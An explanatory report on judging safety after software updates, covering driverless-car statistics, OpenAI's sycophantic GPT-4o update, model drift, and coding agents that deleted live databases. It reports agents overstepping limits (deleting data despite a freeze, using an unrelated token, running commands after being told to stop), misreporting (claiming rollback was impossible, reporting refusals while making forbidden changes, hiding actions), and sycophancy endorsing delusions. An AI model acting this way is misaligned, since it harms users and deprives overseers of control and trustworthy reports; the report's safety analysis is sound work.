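Most of the software stays the same at each update, so the old record is still useful evidence. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) examines how much of that evidence an assessor can keep. The method requires the assessor's beliefs about the old system's failure rate, a stated confidence that the new system is no worse, and the new system's own record. It assumes that each system's failures are independent and occur at a fixed rate.

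The paper proves that giving a new release the same starting assessment as the old one is too optimistic once the new release has started to build up a clean record. This is true even if everyone is certain that the new release is at least as good.

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of four serious crashes per 100 million miles. From the old release's record, the assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that its rate was 2 and a 20% chance that it was 20. The new release is certainly no worse than the old one, and it drives 25 million miles without a serious crash.

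An assessor who simply reuses the old beliefs multiplies each one by the chance of a clean record at that rate:

rate of 2: 0.8 × e^(−0.5) = 0.485

rate of 20: 0.2 × e^(−5) = 0.001

confidence that the rate is within the limit = 0.485 / (0.485 + 0.001) = 99.7%

But the update may have improved a bad release without making it good enough. If the old rate was 20, the new one could be just over 4, which still breaks the limit but is far more likely to produce a clean record:

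rate just over 4: 0.2 × e^(−1) = 0.074

confidence = 0.485 / (0.485 + 0.074) = 87%

The assessor knows that the new release is at least as safe as the old one, but can justify less confidence in it than the first calculation gave. A release with a rate of 20 would almost certainly have had a serious crash within 25 million miles, but one with a rate just over 4 would have a good chance of having none. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the update made nothing worse, the confidence they can justify falls to 79%.

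That last figure depends on evidence about the update, such as regression tests. An assessor has to be confident that an update is "no worse" for particular hazards as well as on average, as Waymo's August 2025 release illustrates.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates the chance that a vehicle will get through its next stage of operation without an accident. This is a more modest goal than proving that its long-run accident rate is low. The calculation starts from some confidence, based on design and testing, that the vehicle is very safe. It assumes the most pessimistic accident rate for the case where that belief is wrong.

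Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new driverless service has a negligible accident rate, and it has driven 25 million miles without an accident. If the rate is not negligible, the worst case is a moderate rate, because a high one would probably have caused an accident already and a very low one would do little harm.

| Next stage | Lowest justified chance of no accident |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million miles | 99.6% |
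| 25 million miles | 97.4% |
| 250 million miles | 92.7% |

Before the first mile, the same reasoning could guarantee only 90%. Safe operation therefore justifies expanding in modest steps, each supporting the next, but not a sudden tenfold expansion. The result holds only if the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. A new software release or a move onto freeways breaks that condition, so the company needs the kind of argument Littlewood and colleagues describe before it can count the earlier miles.

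### Near misses and traffic violations

Because crashes are so rare, a company would like to learn from the events that come before them. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's transport department, concludes that crash statistics alone are not enough and recommends near misses and traffic violations as leading indicators. If Waymo's fleet had 100 near misses per million miles, it would have 2,400 in six weeks. Chance would rarely change that count by more than 4%, but could easily change a count of 16 injury crashes by half.

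The weakness is the link to actual harm, which Perren and colleagues say nobody has yet established and nobody can establish before vehicles are in use. Even a link that held for one release may not hold for the next. In an invented example, the old software has 100 near misses per million miles, and one in 150 ends in an injury. The new software has only 50, but one in 50 ends in an injury:

old release: 100 × 1/150 = 0.67 injuries per million miles

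new release: 50 × 1/50 = 1 injury per million miles

Near misses have halved and injuries have risen by half. This could happen if the company counts a near miss whenever a car brakes hard. A car brakes for a pedestrian only if it has detected one, so software that overlooks more pedestrians would record fewer near misses. Conversely, a release that brakes hard for anything that might be a pedestrian may record more near misses while hitting fewer people.

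A company can test the link between near misses and crashes by checking whether releases with more near misses later have more crashes. With about seven crashes per release in which an airbag deploys, that will take years. Until then, near misses are more useful for helping engineers find possible problems than for showing that a release is safe.

Because the law defines traffic violations, outsiders can count them without the car's own data, as Austin's bus cameras showed. Perren and colleagues recommend using police and public reports as well as vehicle data. But violations differ greatly in danger, so adding them together would produce a meaningless total. A car that crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room has broken a rule but probably reduced the risk, while one that passes a stopped school bus has created a serious hazard.

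It is also hard to tell whether a given number of violations is high, because human drivers commit many that nobody records. A fair comparison would require cameras and sensors in a large sample of ordinary cars.

### A good average and a serious hazard

Waymo's low crash rate can be accurate even if the school bus violations and freeway closures were serious hazards, because the rate counts only crashes. A car that passes a school bus without touching anyone, or drives between cones into an empty lane, isn't counted, and the comparison excludes freeways anyway. Even if a robotaxi had seriously injured a child beside a bus, the fleet's serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

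An average can also hide who bears the remaining risk. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, recommended that automated vehicles should not be more dangerous for any one group of road users, even if they are safer overall. Perren and colleagues adopt this principle. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, but these are broad groups, and children getting off school buses are too small a group to show up in the figures.

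The average is still useful for deciding how to respond to a hazard. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, and human drivers would otherwise cover the same miles, suspending the whole fleet for a month over a fault near school buses would lead to nearly four more such crashes. Restricting the fleet only around bus stops would give up very few of those miles.

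## A ChatGPT update withdrawn within days

Waymo can count its crashes because they leave damage that somebody usually reports. A chatbot can harm someone in a conversation they enjoy and rate highly, so the company that runs it may mistake the harm for success.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. The updated chatbot flattered its users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

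### How the training changed

OpenAI trains its model updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

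The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

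In an invented example, a user describes a poor business plan. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.5. The signal for user approval gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Version | Weight of primary signal | Weight of user approval | Score of frank answer | Score of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
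| With either of two changes | 65% | 35% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| With both changes | 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, but with both, training rewards flattery. Waymo's August release also combined parts that may each have passed their own tests. But OpenAI tested the combined model, so it had a chance to catch the fault.

### Why the tests missed it

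Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and checks its personality and general usefulness. For this update, the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process.

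OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the two versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new version. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because the training had just begun to reward the same kind of approval that the test measured, so the new version should have done well whether or not its advice was good.

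Staff who spend time talking to each new model gave the best warning. Some said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The decision had some justification, since a company that stopped every release over a vague impression would release very little. But OpenAI could have investigated the impression with little effort by having reviewers read a few hundred replies from each version to users who were plainly mistaken and count how often the model agreed. It could then have weighed those counts against the A/B test results.

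### Detection and rollback

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

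OpenAI took its first countermeasure three days after the release began, much faster than Waymo, which took 44 days from the first known school bus event to repair its first cars. OpenAI's fault was easier to notice because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations and users complained about it. If the update had only made the model agree with delusions, which few conversations contain, a weekend of monitoring might have missed the fault.

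A rollback cannot cure older faults, and OpenAI later acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

### The new release rules

OpenAI committed itself to several changes in May 2025:

- Problems with hallucination (false statements presented as fact), deception, reliability or personality can block a release. OpenAI had previously used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.
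- Staff can block a release because of testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even if the A/B results are good.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who have agreed to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and describes their known limitations.

The second rule directly addresses the April mistake. But none of the rules sets a limit on how much worse a model may become before the release has to stop, so the decision depends on the judgement of people who also want to release it. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon find tiresome, but a user who has become dependent on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for a long time.

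### How agreement can endanger people

OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case from Bloomberg in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

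A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous when illness has affected a person's judgement. Someone with bipolar disorder may feel so well during a manic episode that medication seems unnecessary. A friend would probably object, which might lead to a call to the doctor. If a chatbot instead praises the decision to stop taking it, the person may do so without speaking to anyone. Someone who believes that strangers are following them may take a chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation, although it is based only on their own account.

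### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of a crisis. It had worked with clinicians to write detailed descriptions of worrying conversations and of good and bad replies, which it used to analyse real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the results and the improvement after an update to GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model.

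| Sign in the conversation | Users per week | Fall in poor replies in real use | Fall in poor replies judged by clinicians | Pass rate on automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the GPT-5 version of August 2025.

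*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive put the number of weekly users that month at 800 million. Based on that figure, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, with some people in both groups. These signs in text are not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

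The improvement is probably real, since three kinds of measurement agree on its direction, but its size is uncertain. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would leave 26% of the original number (0.75 × 0.35), a total reduction of 74%. The clinicians found a reduction of only 39%. They were judging particularly difficult conversations, which may explain part of the gap. They also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies, and random disagreement makes any real difference look smaller.

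The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old version was bound to score low. The company also uses the same descriptions of good replies to train and grade the model. As with the A/B test in April, good results partly show that the training worked as designed.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many poor replies remain, which is the figure a risk assessment needs most. If one in ten replies to people with signs of psychosis had been poor, a 65% reduction would leave 3.5%, or nearly 20,000 poor replies a week if each of the 560,000 people received one relevant reply. If one in 100 had been poor, fewer than 2,000 would remain. OpenAI does not publish the rate of poor replies in ordinary use.

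### When false alarms outnumber true cases

OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change its estimates, because the conversations are so rare. Suppose that 700 of one million users show signs of psychosis or mania, the 0.07% in OpenAI's estimate. An automated detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
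| Signs present | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Signs absent | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 99% of users correctly, but only 6% of the users it flags show the signs. Counting the flags would therefore overestimate the number of users who show them by a factor of 15.

If analysts know the detector's error rates, they can correct the count:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

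(1.0623% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.07%

But the correction is very sensitive to errors in the false alarm rate. If the analysts believed the rate was 1.05% when it was actually 1%, their corrected figure would be 0.014%, a fifth of the true one.

Having clinicians read a sample of the flagged conversations is safer. In a sample of 1,000, they would find about 59 true cases, which gives a good estimate of the 630. The 70 missed cases are harder to find because they make up only one in every 14,000 unflagged users. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 42,000 of these users for a 95% chance of finding even one.

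The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the company responds to an alarm. If ChatGPT shows a crisis line number to 16 people who don't need it for each one who does, it does little harm. Contacting a relative is more intrusive. Trusted Contact, a feature OpenAI introduced in 2026, can notify a person the user has chosen. Such notifications call for a much stricter detector or a human check, but a stricter detector misses more people in danger.

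### Long conversations

A longer conversation is more likely to contain a harmful reply, even if the risk per reply stays the same. If one in 1,000 replies is harmful, a conversation with ten replies has a 1% chance of containing one, and a conversation with 500 has a 39% chance. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards may also weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might direct someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages.

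*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models with the chat histories of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It gave each model the history up to a certain message and examined the model's next reply. With GPT-5.4, a longer history led to more replies that encouraged delusions and fewer that discouraged violence.

Other tests suggest that safeguards need not weaken as a conversation grows longer. Futurism describes a study that compared new conversations with ones that had a long history, and rated GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 as high-risk. According to 404 Media, the safer models in that study became more cautious in longer conversations. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar contrast over 20 exchanges in the ChatGPT app. GPT-4o recommended outside help most often near the beginning and less often as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 recommended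 it more often towards the end, when a simulated user was likely to need it more.

In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes about signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time, meant to carry warnings from one conversation to later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company's updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. It gives no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

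### Measurements since then

The October improvement did not fully carry over to the next version. In OpenAI's published tests of GPT-5.1 Instant, the mental health score fell from 0.944 to 0.883 and the emotional reliance score from 0.986 to 0.945. Failures doubled on the first test and almost quadrupled on the second, although the self-harm scores rose slightly. By then OpenAI had made both tests part of its pre-release safety review. The six-point drop in the mental health score would have exceeded the three-point margin in the patient monitor example, but OpenAI's public rules contain no such margin.

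A new voice model in July 2026 also had mixed results. OpenAI reported that its self-harm score rose from 0.89 to 0.96, while its emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

The largest independent test, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. They almost never endorsed suicide, but still helped with creative writing when the details suggested that a user was writing about their own death.

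Transluce could test the older models only through the API, which lets other companies' software use a model. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, so the figures for older models may be too high for people who used the app. Even so, a fall from about 70% to 36% or less is too large to dismiss. Moore and colleagues found that every model they tested behaved better than the chatbots in the original conversations, but that newer and larger models were not consistently better than older and smaller ones.

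Most of these tests concern emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, published in September 2026, presents an open set of tests that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI developed the tests with more than 80 mental health experts. It now has more than one billion weekly users, so a problem too mild to be an emergency can still affect many people.

### The court cases

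KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports on lawsuits in San Francisco that blame ChatGPT for self-harm and suicides. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases by December 2026. One concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (2026) describes another, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide.

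A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which means they must prove that a defect caused harm but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company asks people to reserve judgement because first court filings often leave out important circumstances.

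States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and that they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulates users to keep them engaged. In its reply, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI points to its age-specific protections and says that "no system can be perfect".

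The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of risk. Among a billion users, many would have a crisis in any given week even if they had never used ChatGPT, and most people harmed by a chatbot will never sue. The conversation records in the lawsuits may be more useful, because they show what the model replied and which version was running.

### Building on a model that someone else changes

OpenAI could withdraw its own update, but a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model has less control and may not know that the model has changed.

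Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June version also answered fewer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code, but it was better at questions that required several pieces of knowledge. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved on the prime number questions over the same months.

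The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. A model that answers "not prime" every time scores 50% if half the numbers are prime, so a score of 51% may mean only that the model's usual answer has changed. This is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4 had become less capable. The distinction makes little difference to a business, because software that expects plain code can fail when the model adds formatting marks, however good the code is.

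Later models have changed just as much. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with those of an August test that used the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, but in October helpful behaviour was far more common. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests, which suggests that the testing method did not cause the difference in GPT-5's results. OpenAI lists a GPT-5 version dated 3 October, so the researchers may have tested the improved model that the company described publicly on 27 October. The change was welcome, but a business using that model name could have had a very different chatbot for weeks before OpenAI explained the change.

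The simplest protection is version pinning, where a business requests a dated version of a model, which should stay the same until the business chooses to move. This gives the business time to test a new version before adopting it. The model name in the GPT-5 test instead ended in "latest", and a supplier can point such a name at a new version at any time. However, a pinned version also keeps its faults, so a business that had pinned a sycophantic model would not have received the October improvement. Pinning can't avoid changes forever, because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

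Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It tests each version on the same 500 questions, 50 of them from customers who want to stop taking a medicine, and pharmacists have described what an acceptable answer to each must contain. The old version passes 470 and the new one 475. When the pharmacists compare the answers question by question, they find that the new version corrected 20 failures but introduced 15, ten of them on questions about stopping a medicine. The pharmacy should reject the new version despite its higher score, or at least keep it away from those questions.

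Answers also vary without any update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured how often the same version answered a question differently when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). At 7%, about 35 of the pharmacy's 500 answers would differ between runs even if nothing had changed. The pharmacy should therefore run the old version twice to measure this variation before comparing the old version with the new one. If 40 answers differ between the old and new versions, that could easily be chance, while 80 would be clear evidence of a change.

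*A Calibrated Instrument* uses a similar check and criticises earlier studies because none states the smallest change it could have detected. For the pharmacy, a change that affected fewer than about 3% of answers would often go unnoticed. Rare dangers require a more sensitive test, so a test suite needs many difficult questions about each serious hazard as well as a sample of ordinary questions.

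The business must also keep its measuring method fixed. Many companies use a second language model to grade the chatbot's answers, and if the supplier updates that model, the scores can change even when the chatbot has not. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dated snapshot of GPT-5 as their grader, and they also had people grade the main conversations.

The business has to choose between two kinds of test for long conversations. Moore and colleagues replay real histories, so every model responds to the same messages, but a model's replies never influence what the user writes next. Transluce's simulated users react to the model's replies, which can reveal a conversation that gradually goes wrong, but no two models face the same conversation. Replays are better for detecting that a supplier has changed something, and simulations for finding out how conversations might develop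 after the change.

No test suite covers every question, so the pharmacy can switch a small share of its customers to the new version first and have pharmacists read a sample of real conversations, or track complaints on a control chart like the one for sepsis alerts. It should keep the old version available meanwhile, because a business cannot roll back to a model its supplier has retired.

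## AI agents that deleted live data

A software agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and use other companies' services. If a new version of a chatbot misbehaves, its maker can stop the bad answers by restoring the old version, but going back to an earlier model does not bring back company records that an agent has deleted.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

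Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want and an AI agent writes the code. About nine days into the project, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

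The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. The agent also did development work on the same database that held the live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, generated an explanation citing panic over empty query results. A model generates such explanations after the event, so they are weak evidence of the cause.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one himself and got the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. The wrong answer was itself dangerous, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed.

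Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Its work can still affect live data, because when a user publishes an app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the live database that the agent made to the development one. The platform flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but if the user doesn't confirm that a column was renamed, the data in it is lost.

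### Two accidents in 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes an accident on 26 February 2026, when he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. That file was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

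He then copied the old files across. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current list with the old one, which included a live course platform. It proposed removing the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command. Grigorev thought this logical and let the agent run the command, which deleted the platform, its database and every backup he could see. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he had combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

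The other accident happened on 24 April to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. The agent found an access token (a key that software uses to log in) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at its hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

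Crane had created the token to manage domain names and did not know it could delete data. He writes that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. In Railway's own report, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

| Accident | Cause | Loss | Main repairs |
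|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | One database for development and live use | Live records, until Lemkin restored them | Separate databases, better rollback |
| Course platform | Old Terraform file, destroy command allowed to run | About 24 hours offline | Independent backups, deletion protection, no commands run by agents |
| PocketOS | Token with access to the whole account | Three months of bookings, until Railway recovered them | 48-hour delay on every deletion |

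Written rules did not prevent the Replit or PocketOS deletions. In all three cases, the data was restored from a copy that the owner did not know about or could not reach. Amazon found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway had off-site disaster backups, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) describes a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and deleted data, only part of which was restored from backups.

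### Rating what an agent could destroy

A risk assessment for an agent starts with a list of the actions it can take. The list should be based on the credentials the agent can reach, including any stored on the same machine, rather than on the tasks people plan to give it. A list based on PocketOS's plans would have included editing the test environment but not deleting live data.

The next step is to rate each action by how far its effects reach and whether anyone can reverse them. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, distinguishes two kinds of irreversible damage. In one, the tools cannot undo the action, as with a deleted record or a notification already sent. In the other, someone can reset the data but cannot undo the breach of authority, as when an agent pushes through a change without the committee approval it needed.

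The rating also depends on which interface the agent uses. Until April 2026, users could restore a volume deleted from Railway's dashboard for 48 hours, but deletion through its API was immediate and permanent. An assessor who tested only the dashboard would have rated the action as reversible.

Suppose a company's agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year, with these invented figures:

| Wrong action | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss |
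|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code edit, undone from version history | 200 | $20 | $4,000 |
| Test database overwritten | 20 | $200 | $4,000 |
| Email sent to the wrong customers | 4 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Live database deleted, no usable backup | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |

The deletion is expected once in 20 years but accounts for 83% of the total. Halving the number of faulty edits would save $2,000 a year. A backup that works 95% of the time, with $20,000 of disruption whenever the company uses it, would save far more:

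0.05 × (0.95 × $20,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000) = $3,450 instead of $50,000

The hard part is the 0.05. If the agent issued 500 delete commands last year and none touched live data, the rule of three still allows up to three such deletions a year. The company can do better by counting the more common steps that lead to one. Suppose the logs show that one delete command in 100 has the wrong target, and tests show that one wrong target in 100 is live:

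500 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.05 a year

Counting agents' unsafe actions requires a careful reading of their logs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports an audit that found 65 unsafe actions in agents' records. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. A search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Success rates can't replace reading the logs either, because an agent can complete a task while breaching policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study of web agents in which nearly 40% of successful tasks involved a policy breach.

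### How often agents cause damage in tests

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker. The collection cannot be used to calculate how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed safely in the same period. Controlled tests can measure that rate for the situations they cover.

Khurdi ran nine models on 20 office tasks, for a total of 2,128 runs. Each run started from a fresh copy of a simulated company's database, and a program compared the database before and after the run. In one task, the agent had to wait for a committee's approval before making an irreversible change. Llama 3.3 70B went ahead without approval in 12 of 16 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 16. In another task, Mistral's model caused damage in 12 of 16 runs and deleted records in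 nine of those 12.

No model caused damage on every run of any task in the main test group, so one clean run is poor evidence that a model is safe on a task. In the development group, when a model was known to cause damage on a task, a single run missed the problem 80% of the time. At Opus 4.6's failure rate of 16%, a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

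Models in one family made the forbidden change while reporting that they had refused. A reviewer who read only the agent's report would have recorded a safe refusal. This is a good reason to check the database itself, as Khurdi's program did.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do after a harmless error, such as a missing file, a dead web link or a refused permission. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent did something the paper rated as medium or high in severity, such as searching private files, changing access settings or emailing strangers. In half of these runs, it did not tell the user what it had done. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help.

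The researchers caused an error in every run, so the 65% is not a rate for ordinary work. Much of the behaviour they counted destroyed nothing, and they relied on a language model to classify it. But the accidents fit the same pattern. The agent at PocketOS encountered a mismatched credential before the deletion, and the agent on Replit encountered empty query results.

### Safeguards and how they fail

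Separate test and live systems keep a mistake in one from reaching the other, provided the credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a test environment, but the token worked in both that environment and the live system.

Narrow permissions would have stopped that deletion, because a token that could only manage domain names could not have deleted a volume. This protection fails when people grant broad access for convenience or leave an old key on the machine. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from everything else, is stricter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. That upkeep gives users a reason to switch it off.

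Backups offer little protection if the command that deletes the data can delete them too. Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups in the volume they were meant to protect, and Terraform's destroy command deleted Grigorev's snapshots along with the database. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automated job also restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. This shows that the backup can be restored, but it would not reveal that an agent had corrupted some of the records a week earlier. Up to a day's work could also still be lost.

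Makers of the underlying tools can delay or remove dangerous commands. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, and *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announces that the database tool Prisma has removed its reset command. These repairs work whichever model the customer uses, and they also protect against human mistakes. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer reports deleting the wrong live volume on 13 April, and an employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent. Railway therefore had a warning 11 days before the PocketOS accident. A delay does not help if nobody notices the loss in time, or if the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it.

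Rate limits work best against damage that builds up over many actions. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an accident with Claude Code in which files disappeared at about 466 a second. A limit of 100 deletions a minute would have kept the loss in that time to about 200 files. But the same limit would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, which was a single command. Similarly, spending limits can stop an agent from renting hundreds of servers, but not from deleting a database, because that costs almost nothing.

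A stop function works only if somebody uses it in time, and nobody could have done so in nine seconds. It also has to cut off the agent's access. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. As with the aircraft's brakes, stopping can also create a hazard, for instance if it leaves a database half converted to a new format.

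### When confirmation becomes routine

The remaining safeguard is to have a person approve each risky command. The main objection is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests, but that figure alone is weak evidence that they have stopped reading them, because most commands are safe and deserve approval.

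A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to Anthropic's published results, as reported by Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier that checks each command at runtime caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made such automated review the default for most individual and team users.

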